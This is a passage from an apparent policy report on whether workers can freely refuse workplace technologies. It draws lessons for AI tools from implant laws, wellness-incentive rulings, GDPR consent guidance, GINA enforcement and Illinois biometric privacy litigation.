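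Meanwhile, the company was moving away from implants in its products. Three Square Market's *The Microchip* (2018) describes "serious backlash" over privacy and religion, and says the company had installed a system that used only non-implanted devices. The payments company Cantaloupe bought the business for $41 million in December 2022 (Cantaloupe, 2022). Cantaloupe later agreed to a takeover by a competitor, and the US government proposed that the merged firm sell Three Square Market's American business to the vending-machine maker Seaga (FTC, *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*). No one seems to have reported whether any staff still use their chips, or how the company later treated those who declined.

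### Why people might not say no

*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) looked at what might stop workers from refusing these technologies. The researchers held six focus groups of about 90 minutes, one of which had a single member because of late rescheduling. The 15 participants came from 10 organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. The researchers sought out managers, lawyers, AI developers, union organisers and others who had thought about privacy or consent.

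The researchers asked each group to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their own wellbeing. In the scenario, managers encourage workers to use the app but don't require it. Participants then judged the app against a definition of consent from sexual health education, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

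Several participants described consent at work as tacit or expected. They thought people might agree to avoid disappointing a manager, or because they feared for their job. One pointed out that Amazon's warehouse workers had probably signed something agreeing to wear a wristband, but the alternative was not to work there. Another worried that the employer could see who had opened the app even if its data were encrypted.

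Chowdhary and colleagues also showed the groups possible remedies. One was a clearer consent screen, which let people ask questions and choose what data to share. Participants liked parts of it, but one said it was still designed on the assumption that people would agree. Another was a meeting in which workers could discuss their concerns with their manager and one of the app's developers. Some participants thought this could make things worse. One said that attending would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns", and another did not want to reveal to a manager that they were autistic. A law that required such a meeting before workers could decline an AI tool might therefore increase the pressure to accept.

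Participants disagreed about requests. One thought an invitation to all staff would be fine but that singling someone out would be coercive. Washington's implant law doesn't make this distinction, but a law on AI could. For example, it could let an employer announce a new chatbot to the whole company but not privately ask the one employee who hasn't tried it to do so.

The study shows how pressure could work but doesn't measure how common it is. Its 15 participants were selected partly because they knew about the subject, and they discussed Amellio, an imaginary app that none of them had to accept or refuse. Much of what they said would apply to AI tools, but Amellio reads people's moods and health, and workers may feel less need to refuse a program that summarises documents.

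### How large a reward is too large?

The same problem has been hard to resolve in American law on wellness programmes, in which employers reward staff for having health checks or answering questions about their health. The Americans with Disabilities Act relaxes its limits on medical examinations for a "voluntary" health programme, and the federal genetic information law has a similar exception. Congress did not define "voluntary" in either law.

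The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) at first said that a programme was not voluntary if the employer paid for the protected information. In 2016 it changed its position and issued rules that let employers offer a discount, or impose a penalty, of up to 30% of the cost of one person's health insurance, or about $1,800 a year. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended incentives and thought the rules were too strict in many ways.

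In August 2017, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for AARP in *AARP v. EEOC*. He noted that dictionaries define "voluntary" as either free from coercion or without payment. Under the second meaning, any reward would be too much. Bates accepted that the EEOC could choose the first meaning, and AARP agreed that some rewards were allowed. But the agency still had to explain why a reward of 30% was voluntary and a larger one was not, and Bates found that it had not.

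The agency had taken the 30% limit from HIPAA, a federal law that, among other things, stops health insurers from charging people more because they are ill. That law does not require participation to be voluntary, so its limit does not show when a reward becomes coercive. The agency also copied the limit incorrectly. HIPAA caps rewards only in programmes that require people to meet a health standard, which were 5% of programmes at large firms in 2015, and it bases the cap on the cost of family cover where the family can take part. The agency also cited "current insurance rates", but admitted that it had not analysed them. It relied, too, on a letter from the American Heart Association, which supported the 30% figure but said that a programme with such a large incentive did not seem completely voluntary.

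Bates criticized the agency most for ignoring what the money would mean to different people. Commenters had said that a 30% penalty would double what most employees paid for insurance, and that $1,800 was roughly two months' rent. One survey in the record counted people earning under $23,000 as low-wage and those earning over $57,000 as high-wage. A penalty of $1,800 is nearly 8% of a year's pay at $23,000 and about 3% at $57,000. If a reward can coerce, the same sum may coerce a cleaner but not a manager.

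Bates did not decide that 30% was coercive, and at first left the rules in force to avoid disruption. The agency then said that replacement rules would probably not apply until 2021. In the second *AARP v. EEOC* (2017) opinion, issued that December, Bates called this delay unacceptable and struck down the incentive provisions, effective 1 January 2019.

No rule has replaced the old limit since. In January 2021 the agency proposed allowing only token rewards in most programmes, such as a water bottle or small gift card, according to JD Supra. It soon suspended the proposal, SHRM reported. The EEOC's *Removal of ADA Appendix Sections* (2024) deleted the last explanation of the old limit. The disability law still requires participation to be voluntary, but its regulations no longer set a maximum reward. HIPAA's separate limits still apply, Howard & Howard point out, and so does an older rule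 against paying workers for their genetic information.

Workers can still bring individual lawsuits. Yale University charged some unionised staff $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they stayed out of its wellness programme. Workers sued in 2019, and Yale settled in 2022 for about $1.3 million, so the court never decided whether the programme was voluntary.

A legislature that only required AI use to be "voluntary" would probably face the same problem. California's implant law avoids much of it by listing the benefits that an employer may not make conditional on consent. A cap on rewards would be harder to write. Setting the cap as a share of the worker's pay would at least account for income, but someone would still have to justify the percentage.

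### Europe's presumption against consent

European data protection law comes close to assuming that workers can't freely consent, but it limits the consequences of that assumption. The General Data Protection Regulation contains Wasbin's preferred test of whether a person can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. Because workers depend on their employer, the Board considers their consent "unlikely to be freely given" and says employers should not rely on it for most data processing at work.

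The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example is a film crew filming in part of an office. The employer may ask the staff who sit there for consent if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during the shoot.

This does not void employment contracts, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. An employer can still use bank details to pay wages, or keep records the law requires, without asking for consent. It may also rely on its own legitimate interests if the worker's rights do not outweigh them. In effect, the employer has to justify its use of the data instead of relying on the worker's signed consent.

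The Dutch regulator enforced the rule in April 2020, when it fined a company €725,000 for scanning employees' fingerprints to record attendance. The law gives fingerprints special protection, so the company needed either explicit consent or an exemption, such as the one for scans necessary for security. The regulator found that the company had neither. The company could not show that employees had agreed freely, and employees had seen the scans as compulsory.

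For AI tools, the European rule applies more to records of use than to the work itself. Logs of who used a chatbot, and how often, are personal data, so an employer generally can't justify using them in performance reviews by having staff tick a consent box. But an employer doesn't need consent to order staff to write reports with the chatbot, because that is an instruction about the job. The Board's exception would still be a good test of whether a tool is optional, and most of the "optional" AI that employers count towards ratings would fail it.

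### Following the people who refuse

Refusal rates alone can't show whether employees consent freely. A high rate, as at Three Square Market, shows that many people can refuse, but a low rate may mean only that everyone likes the tool. A more useful test would be for an employer to offer an optional AI tool to 20 teams and let managers see who declined in only 10 of them. If 70% accepted where managers could see and 50% where they could not, about a fifth of the staff would seem to be agreeing because their managers could see their choice.

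Researchers would also need to know what happens later to people who refuse. Three Square Market was too small to show much. If 10% of the 44 who declined had been promoted, compared with 20% of the 41 who accepted, the gap could easily have been due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 200 people in each group. Large employers have far more staff, and their chatbot logs and personnel files already contain most of the necessary data, but these employers have little reason to publish it.

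Even a clear gap in promotions between employees who use AI and those who decline it might not show that employers penalise refusal, because people who use a good tool may earn their promotions by doing better work. The best evidence would come from jobs such as claims processing, where someone measures output separately from the manager's rating. If people who declined the AI produced as much as their colleagues but still got lower ratings, the employer would be penalising them for refusing.

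Researchers should also ask workers what they expect to happen if they refuse, since people act on their fears as well as on the real risk. If refusing is safe but workers believe otherwise, employers could fix much of the problem by publishing what happened to people who refused. This wouldn't help if those people had lost pay or promotions, because the figures would only confirm that the others were right to agree.

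## Are early laws enforced? The record on genetic information

A right to refuse does little to protect workers if nobody enforces it. There are no known violations of the implant laws, so it is unclear whether they would be enforced. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) is a better test. Since its employment rules took effect in November 2009, workers have filed several thousand complaints, and a jury has awarded $2.2 million to two warehouse workers.

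### What the law forbids

GINA's employment rules apply to unions, employment agencies and employers with at least 15 staff. They protect "genetic information", which *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (Areheart and Roberts, 2019) divides into a worker's genetic tests, relatives' genetic tests, and relatives' illnesses. Relatives can be as distant as a great-great-grandparent or a first cousin once removed. Congress included relatives' illnesses because an employer could use family history in place of a genetic test.

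GINA's definition of genetic information leaves out a worker's sex, age and own diagnosed illnesses, which other laws cover. GINA protects a woman whose test shows a high risk of breast cancer, but if her employer dismisses her because she has the disease, she has to rely on disability law.

Employers may not request, require or buy genetic information. EEOC's *What You Should Know* adds that they may not use it in any employment decision, including hiring, firing, pay and promotion. If they lawfully hold such information, they must keep it confidential. The ban on requests is like the one in Washington's implant law.

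The ban on obtaining genetic information has six exceptions. An employer may learn it inadvertently, for example when a worker mentions a sister's cancer in conversation. The employer may ask for it in a voluntary wellness programme, when handling medical leave, or when monitoring the effects of toxic substances at work. Employers may buy newspapers and other public documents that happen to contain family medical history, for example in obituaries. Forensic laboratories may test their own staff's DNA for quality control.

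A worker who wants to sue must first file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The agency can sue on the worker's behalf or leave the worker to do so. A court can order back pay or reinstatement. It can also award damages for distress and to punish the employer, but GINA caps those damages at $50,000 to $300,000 per worker, depending on the employer's size. The same cap applies in disability cases. Littler's *Annual Report on EEOC Developments* (2026) describes one in which a jury awarded a deaf truck driver $36 million in punitive damages, which the cap cut to $300,000. GINA has no statutory damages, meaning a set sum owed for any violation, so someone whose employer only asked a forbidden question has to persuade a court that the question did harm or deserves punishment.

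The law covers only intentional discrimination. Congress told a commission to consider after six years whether the law should also cover policies that unintentionally disadvantage people with certain genes. Such a built-in review might reassure critics of early laws, but when Areheart and Roberts wrote, the commission was more than four years overdue and had not met.

### Why Congress did not wait

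Members of Congress began introducing bills on genetic discrimination in the early 1990s, around the time scientists started sequencing the human genome. The lawmakers were mainly worried about health insurance. Until the main rules of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 took effect in 2014, insurers selling to individuals could often refuse people who seemed likely to fall ill, or charge them more. Most insured people of working age got their coverage through an employer, so employers had a reason to avoid workers with expensive health risks.

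This put people with a family history of disease in a difficult position. A genetic test might help a woman's doctors catch breast cancer early, but she might lose the insurance she needed to treat it if the result was bad. Some people avoided tests for their children's sake. In a survey from 2000 that Areheart and Roberts cite, 67% of genetic counsellors said that patients considering tests for adult-onset conditions were very worried about discrimination. Researchers and testing companies needed people to take tests, and became some of the law's firmest supporters.

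Congress had a few cases to cite. Its findings mention the secret tests at the Burlington Northern railway and Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research centre in California whose employees had sued over genetic screening. The findings also say that the law should allay people's concerns about "the potential for discrimination" so that they would take tests. Congress was therefore responding to a fear of discrimination as well as to actual cases. President Clinton had already barred federal agencies from using genetic information in employment decisions in 2000 (EEOC, 2025). The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 0 and the House by 414 to 1.

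### A few hundred charges a year

| Fiscal year | Charges with a genetic claim | All charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2011 | 245 | 99,947 | 0.25% |
| 2012 | 280 | 99,412 | 0.28% |
| 2013 | 333 | 93,727 | 0.36% |
| 2014 | 333 | 88,778 | 0.38% |
| 2015 | 257 | 89,385 | 0.29% |
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
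| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2022 | 444 | 73,485 | 0.60% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

The counts of genetic-information charges up to 2017 are from Areheart and Roberts, and those for 2018 to 2020 are from the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data*. Lathrop GPM's *EEOC FY2022 Statistics Released* gives the 2022 figure, and the EEOC gives the 2023 figure. The totals are from Littler.

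Workers filed only 201 charges in GINA's first full year, compared with more than 16,000 in 1993, the first full year of the Americans with Disabilities Act. After three years of data, Barnes & Thornburg's *GINA Much Ado About Nothing* concluded that there had been less litigation than employers had feared.

Charges involving genetic information more than doubled in 2020, although total charges fell. The pandemic is the most likely explanation. Many employers began asking about COVID-19, and asking whether a worker's relatives had it counts as a request for family medical history. If that is the reason, a law written with DNA tests in mind covered a practice that nobody foresaw in 2008.

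Workers who file genetic charges seem to do about as well as those who file other kinds. Between 2016 and 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 charges that included a genetic claim. About 19% of them ended in a settlement or other benefit for the worker, or in a finding that the claim had merit, compared with 17.5% of all charges in 2025. The payments were modest, totaling about $2.8 million over the five years, or roughly $2,000 for each charge closed. Some of that money was presumably for other claims in the same charge.

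### The agency's lawsuits

By January 2020 the EEOC had filed 12 lawsuits with a genetic claim. The agency received few charges about genetic information, but it was more willing to sue over them than over charges in general. It filed about one suit for every 210 genetic charges. Across charges of all kinds, it filed 1,652 suits from 2010 to 2019, or about one for every 540 charges.

The agency has filed only a few such suits since. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that 1.8% of the agency's 111 suits that year, or two suits, involved GINA. Littler's breakdown of the 94 suits filed in 2025 lists none. In 2025 the agency lost a sixth of its staff, and for much of the year it had too few commissioners to approve its larger cases. It also had new priorities, such as challenging diversity programmes and protecting religious workers.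 A law that depends on a public agency for enforcement can become much weaker even if its text stays the same.

Most of the known settlements concern a question about family medical history on a form. Typically, an employer makes a job offer and sends the applicant for a medical examination, where the examiner asks which diseases run in the family. Founders Pavilion, a nursing home in New York State, paid $370,000 in 2014 to settle the agency's first GINA case on behalf of a class, which also included disability and pregnancy claims. The 138 people who had been asked about their family medical history received $110,400 of the settlement, or $800 each.

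In 2023 the discount chain Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million after requiring 498 applicants at an Alabama distribution centre to say whether relatives had conditions such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. It had also withdrawn offers from people with high blood pressure or poor sight in one eye. Even if all the money had gone to the 498, each would have received only about $2,000. But the company stopped requiring medical examinations for those jobs after the agency sued.

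A 2024 case more closely resembles pressure to use AI at work. Factor One Source Pharmacy sold expensive drugs for haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. According to the EEOC, it asked job applicants whether they or their children had the disease, so that it could hire potential customers. It then pressed employees to buy the drugs from its own pharmacy. Those who refused lost their jobs, while those who bought the drugs there kept theirs, even when their performance reviews were worse. The company paid $515,000 and had to stop penalising employees who didn't use its pharmacy. A worker would need a similar comparison with colleagues' reviews to show that an employer had punished someone for not using an AI tool. Few workers can see those reviews, but an agency can demand them.

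### Ten years of court cases

Areheart and Roberts searched two legal databases for every federal decision on a GINA employment claim from November 2009 to June 2018 and found 184. In about 60% of them, the worker had pleaded no facts that could support a genetic claim. Often the worker had sued under every federal discrimination law. After setting those decisions aside and grouping the rest by dispute, the researchers had 48 cases with a plausible claim.

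Workers got a favourable result in 12 of the 48. Seven of those results were procedural or left the dispute unresolved, for example by ordering an employer to hand over documents. That leaves five clearer wins in almost nine years. The count excludes out-of-court settlements, so workers may have done better than this suggests.

No one won a claim of discrimination based on genetic test results, the main kind of discrimination Congress had wanted to prevent. Areheart and Roberts also say they found no cases alleging it, but this is slightly too strong, because their footnotes cite a 2012 New Jersey case in which a worker seems to have alleged it. The court found the allegation implausible.

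Most of the successful cases involved requests for genetic information. In Lee v. City of Moraine Fire Department, an Ohio city required firefighters to have an annual medical exam, with a questionnaire that asked about heart disease in the family. The department fired a firefighter for insubordination after he refused the exam. It blamed the doctor for adding the question, but the court held that the doctor was acting for the department, which had plainly asked for genetic information.

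Claims about how an employer had used genetic information were much harder to win, because the worker had to show that the employer knew the information and acted on it. In Punt v. Kelly Services, a temporary worker had told colleagues that breast cancer ran in her family, and lost her placement after missing work for cancer tests. The appeals court said that connecting her family history to the decision to end her placement would require "rank speculation".

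Other workers lost because they misread the definition. In nine of the 18 cases that depended on the meaning of "genetic information", workers argued in effect that race, or a condition such as an allergy or HIV, was genetic because it was biological. Some judges also read the definition more narrowly than it is written. One decided that a mother's AIDS was not genetic information because her adult child could no longer catch it from her, although the statute covers relatives' illnesses whether or not they are hereditary.

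Twenty-six of the 48 workers sued after losing their jobs, and only five had suffered no obvious penalty at work. This is discouraging for a law against pressuring workers to use AI, because most people under that pressure still have their jobs. A ban on requests lets them sue at once, but the GINA cases suggest that few will do so until they have less to lose.

### Lowe v. Atlas Logistics

The largest known award under GINA came from a case in which an employer used DNA tests to identify a culprit, not to detect disease. Atlas Logistics ran warehouses for grocery products near Atlanta, and in 2012 someone began defecating on the floor of one of them. The company compared the times and places with staff schedules and drew up a list of suspects that included Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds. It asked both men for cheek swabs, and a laboratory compared their DNA with the faeces. Neither man matched,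 and both kept their jobs.

They sued Atlas anyway for requesting and obtaining their genetic information. Atlas argued that Congress had meant to cover only tests that reveal a risk of disease, and that this one could only identify a person. In May 2015 Judge Amy Totenberg ruled for the workers on that question without a trial, because the statute's definition of a genetic test doesn't mention disease. The statute's exception for forensic laboratories supports this reading, since they would hardly need one if the law didn't cover identity tests.

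The jury only had to decide how much Atlas should pay. In June it awarded the two men $475,000 for emotional distress and $1.75 million in punitive damages. The cap limited them to $600,000 between them, but that is still a large sum for two people who had not lost pay or a promotion.

The request and the test were enough for Lowe and Reynolds to prove their case. They did not have to show that Atlas had threatened them, or that they would have refused if they had felt free to. Under a law that banned only coercion, Atlas could have argued that both men had agreed to the swab.

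The case also bears on the sceptics' complaint that early laws lock in early guesses. The definition was broad enough to cover a use that Congress had not planned for. But it may be too narrow in other respects, since it is unclear whether it covers gut bacteria or epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes, sometimes caused by smoking, that affect how genes work without altering the DNA.

### A law that few people know about

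Many people had never heard of GINA, so it could not reassure them. In a nationally representative survey from 2011, only 16% of Americans knew of it. Areheart and Roberts cite a smaller study in which 26 of 295 people had heard of the law and ten understood what it covered. In a study of 1,699 people, 54% had not heard of it and 29% were worried about genetic discrimination by employers. Doctors were little better informed, since 54.5% of 401 family physicians knew nothing of the law. More than half the people in each survey were unaware of GINA, though the figures vary widely, perhaps because the surveys reached different kinds of people.

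There is little sign that the law made people less afraid. Areheart and Roberts conclude that rates of medical genetic testing stayed roughly flat during its first decade. In a 2018 study they cite, 13% of patients turned down genetic testing over worries about privacy and discrimination. Miller and Tucker found that the earlier state bans had no measurable effect on testing either.

Some of the remaining fear is reasonable. GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and in most states a life insurer may still use a genetic test. GINA's effect is difficult to isolate because, from 2014, the Affordable Care Act banned health insurers from turning people away for any medical risk. For workplace AI, the main lesson is that a right to refuse needs publicity, because a worker who has never heard of it will feel the same pressure as before.

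### Illinois finds an old law

Illinois passed the Genetic Information Privacy Act in 1998, ten years before GINA, and strengthened it in 2008. Like the federal law, it forbids employers to ask for genetic information, including family medical history, as a condition of a job but, unlike GINA, it lets workers sue without going to an agency first. Hinshaw's *A Surge in Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act (GIPA) Claims Poses Threat* lists statutory damages of $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees.

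Hardly anyone used Illinois's genetic privacy law against employers at first. Inside Privacy's *Employers Beware* describes only a few cases in the first 25 years, mostly about genetic testing companies. Then lawyers noticed that a question about family illness in a job medical might entitle each applicant to at least $2,500. By August 2023 they had filed more than ten class actions in Cook County, which includes Chicago, according to Nixon Peabody's *The Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024) counted at least 30 proposed class actions filed in federal court or moved there since the start of 2023. In under two years, one state's law had led to more than twice as many proposed class actions in federal court as the number of genetic suits the EEOC had filed nationwide in a decade.

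The amounts at stake explain much of this. If Illinois law had applied to the 498 Dollar General applicants, the company would have owed about $1.2 million for one negligent violation per applicant, or about $7.5 million if the violations were reckless. The federal settlement was $1 million and also covered people with disability claims.

Employers have lost most of the known early rulings. In July 2024 a federal court in Chicago refused to dismiss suits against United Airlines and the railway Union Pacific. The hospital group HSHS argued in 2025 that its questions about family history were routine medical ones, but the court disagreed, according to National Law Review's *Getting Too Personal*. These rulings let the cases continue but do not decide who wins. Constangy's *The Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act and a case of no harm* reports that an improper question did not lead to liability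 in Henry v. AbbVie, which was brought by a man who had applied through a staffing agency to work at the drug company.

Employers were still worried about new suits in early 2026, when Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026) reported that dozens had been filed over the previous few years. Many of the people suing were job applicants, who have less to fear from an employer than its current staff do. That may be one reason the law finally came into use.

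### Why so few cases?

GINA's numbers may be low because the law deterred employers, because workers don't know their rights, or because employers never wanted the information. As with the implant laws, a short list of violations can't by itself show whether employers were deterred or were never interested. But the genetic record contains more evidence, which suggests different explanations for tests and for family history.

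Lack of demand seems the best explanation for why employers don't use genetic tests. They showed little interest in testing before GINA, and no one had reported a case under the state laws that preceded it. Sequencing a whole genome cost about $1,000 by the late 2010s, so price alone no longer explains why employers don't test. But a test is still a poor predictor of how well someone will do a job over the next few years, and since 2014 insurers have had to ignore health risks when they set premiums for small employers. Deterrence may have helped, particularly at large companies that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and so have more to gain from avoiding workers who may become ill, but no one has produced good evidence that it did.

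Family history is different, because employers did ask for it. The EEOC was still settling cases over such questions 14 years after the rules took effect, and the Illinois suits allege that the practice was widespread. Many of these employers probably weren't trying to screen out people with genetic risks. Doctors routinely ask about family illness, and someone may have copied a standard form without checking it, but the law still had not stopped employers from asking. The scarcity of complaints did not show that they were complying either, since cases in Illinois rose from a few to dozens with no obvious change in what employers did.

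Ignorance of the law therefore explains much, but not all, of why so few applicants complained about family history questions. An applicant who knew the question was illegal would still have had little reason to complain to a federal agency, wait for an investigation, and perhaps collect $800. Under the Illinois law, an applicant could collect more money and find a lawyer willing to take the case. Lawyers became more aware of genetic rights in 2023, though public awareness probably didn't rise much.

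### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could use GINA's size limit to test whether the law deters employers. Federal law allows an employer with 14 workers to ask about family medical history, but not one with 16. In states with no stricter rule, researchers could compare the medical forms that employers just above and just below the limit give to applicants. If the larger employers asked about family history much less often, the law would seem to be deterring them. Researchers would need to allow for disability law, which has the same size limit and also restricts medical questions.

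An experiment could test whether ignorance of GINA keeps people from complaining. It would tell a random half of a large group of job applicants what the law forbids, and later ask all of them whether an employer had asked about their family's medical history and whether they had complained. If the informed half complained far more often, ignorance was reducing complaints. If they recognised the violation but still did not complain, the problem would be the remedy the law offers.

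Employers' demand for genetic tests is easiest to see where the law doesn't apply. GINA does not cover the US military, and many countries have no equivalent law. If employers that are free to ask for genetic tests rarely do, American employers probably wouldn't ask for many without GINA either.

The companies that run job medicals could provide the most direct evidence. They use standard forms for many employers and presumably keep old versions. If they removed the family-history questions in 2009 or 2010, the federal law changed what employers did without anyone having to sue. If the questions disappeared only after 2023, and only in Illinois, the change came from the threat of paying $2,500 for each person asked.

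## What happens when workers can sue: the Illinois biometric law

The lawyers who began using Illinois's genetic privacy law in 2023 had a model in earlier suits under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Lawyers have filed thousands of class actions under that act since 2015, according to Legal Newsline (2026). Most of these suits accuse employers of scanning workers without the required paperwork. No other American law on body-linked technology has brought so many workers' claims to court, so Illinois is the best place to see what a private right of action does. But the act gives workers less protection than its reputation suggests, because an employer can still dismiss anyone who refuses a scan.

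### A duty to ask, not a right to refuse

By 2008, companies were testing fingerprint payment in Chicago's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. One of them, Pay By Touch, had gone bankrupt, leaving its customers unsure who would end up with their fingerprints. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) opens with findings that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint, and that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known". The legislature acted fairly early, though some employers already had scanners.

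An employer that wants staff to clock in by fingerprint has to do four things:

1. Publish a policy on when it will destroy the prints. The deadline is when it no longer needs them or three years after its last contact with the worker, whichever comes first.
2. Tell each worker in writing that it is collecting or storing a print.
3. Explain in writing what the print is for and how long the company will keep it.
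4. Get a written release from each worker.

The employer may not sell the prints. It may share them with another company, such as the one that runs the timeclock, only with the worker's consent or on one of a few other legal grounds, such as a warrant. It must also store them with reasonable care. A worker can sue for the fixed sum of $1,000 or $5,000 if the employer breaches any of these duties. Workers who lost more can claim their actual losses instead, and the employer may have to pay their lawyers.

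The act regulates how employers obtain consent but lets them require it. It defines a written release as informed written consent, which can be an electronic signature, and for employees the definition also includes "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An employer can therefore put the form among the hiring papers and withdraw the offer if an applicant won't sign. It can also dismiss an employee of ten years who objects to a new scanner. The act doesn't protect these people, though other laws may help a few of them, such as the religious objector at Consol Energy.

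A similar law for AI tools would probably do little for a worker who would rather not use a chatbot, because the employer would add a page about AI to the hiring papers and the worker would sign it.

The act also fully exempts government agencies, contractors while they are working for state or local government, and banks and other firms covered by a federal financial privacy law.

### Seven quiet years

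Almost no one sued under the act before 2015, though some employers seem to have been breaking it. Latrina Cothron, who managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, alleged that soon after she joined in 2004 the company began requiring staff to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers. She said the company did not ask for her consent until 2018. If so, White Castle broke the law for about ten years before anyone sued it.

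No violations of the implant laws are on record, and unnoticed violations like these are less likely under them. Workers can easily fail to notice that their employer never gave them a form, but they would notice a compulsory implant.

The first lawsuits were about software that recognised faces in photographs on sites such as Facebook. Lawyers then turned to timeclocks, but it was unclear whether a worker could sue over a missing form if its absence had caused no other harm. The act lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, but doesn't define "aggrieved".

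In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court decided whether people could sue under the law without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Stacy Rosenbach had bought a theme park season pass for her 14-year-old son, Alexander, before a school trip in 2014. Park staff scanned his thumb, and he came home without any paperwork. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no harm, and an appeals court agreed that a "technical violation" was not enough. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in January 2019. It held that a person is aggrieved as soon as someone violates their legal right, so Alexander could sue over the missing notice and release alone. Chief Justice Lloyd Karmeier called the injury "real and significant", as quoted by Legal Newsline.

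A commentator on Eric Goldman's blog, in *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), objected that the court had assumed Six Flags could easily get consent. A theme park would have needed a parent's signature, and a website can't ask every stranger in a user's photographs. Employers can get consent more easily because they meet every worker on the first day and may require a signature, so most of the employers in these suits could have avoided them with a signed consent form.

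Lawyers responded quickly to the ruling. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 cases in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020.

### How many violations are 1,500 scans?

The next dispute began over time limits. White Castle argued that Cothron had sued too late, because any violation had happened in 2008, when she first scanned her finger after the act took effect. She replied that every later scan was a new violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with her by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the system had to capture her print each time to compare it with the stored copy, so each scan was a new collection.

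The dissenters thought White Castle could obtain a given fingerprint only once, however often it checked the print afterwards. In their view, a person loses control of a fingerprint at the first scan and loses nothing more at later scans. They also quoted the court's earlier description of the act as giving people "the power to say no by withholding consent". That description fits a theme park's customers fairly well, but Cothron's complaint, which the dissenters also quoted, described scanning as a condition of her employment.

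White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. The court's majority did not think the potential liability could change the meaning of the law's text, but it stressed that judges may award less than the full sum and need not ruin a business. It also invited the legislature to revisit the question.

There is a reasonable argument for counting every scan. If only the first one counts, an employer that has already scanned workers without the form has little financial reason to correct the mistake for them. Counting every scan makes delay expensive, but it also makes the penalty depend on how often people open a door or clock out for lunch, which has little to do with how badly the employer behaved.

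In the first case under the act to reach a jury, Richard Rogers, a truck driver, sued the railway BNSF for requiring him to register his fingerprints to enter its rail yards. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 violations, one for each driver rather than one for each scan, and the award came to $228 million. The judge later set the award aside because damages under the act are discretionary. BNSF settled in 2024 for $75 million, or about $1,640 per driver before lawyers' fees.

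In August 2024 the state adopted roughly that way of counting. An employer that repeatedly takes the same print from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the worker is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The legislature did not specify whether the change applied to lawsuits already filed, and federal trial judges disagreed about this. In November 2024 one judge, Elaine Bucklo, ruled that it did, but she changed her mind four months later.

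In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the region, the Seventh Circuit, decided three of these cases together in Clay v. Union Pacific. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said the railway had made him scan his fingerprints on entering and leaving its facilities, about 1,500 times in all (Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) sets out the claim). If every violation was intentional or reckless, the two ways of counting give very different results:

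counting every scan: 1,500 × $5,000 = $7,500,000

counting each person once: 1 × $5,000 = $5,000

Under Illinois law, a change in procedure or remedies normally applies to pending cases, while a change in people's rights and duties applies only to later conduct. The workers and drivers argued that Cothron had made every scan a violation, so the amendment wiped out liability that companies had already incurred. The Seventh Circuit disagreed because the legislature had changed the section on damages but not the section on employers' duties, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) gives another reason, which is that judges could always award less than the full amount, or nothing, so no one had been guaranteed the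 larger sum.

The ruling is a federal court's prediction of how Illinois judges would decide, and they remain free to disagree. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that the state's appeals courts had not yet ruled on the point. The ruling may keep some cases out of federal court, because class actions usually qualify only if more than $5 million is at stake. At $5,000 a person, that requires more than 1,000 workers.

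The suits have continued, and a large employer can still owe a lot of money under a cap of one payment per person. In August 2026 Judge LaShonda Hunt allowed a class of possibly more than 22,000 drivers to proceed against Union Pacific, according to *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (Bilyk, 2026). With one payment per driver, the railway could owe $22 million for negligence or $110 million for recklessness.

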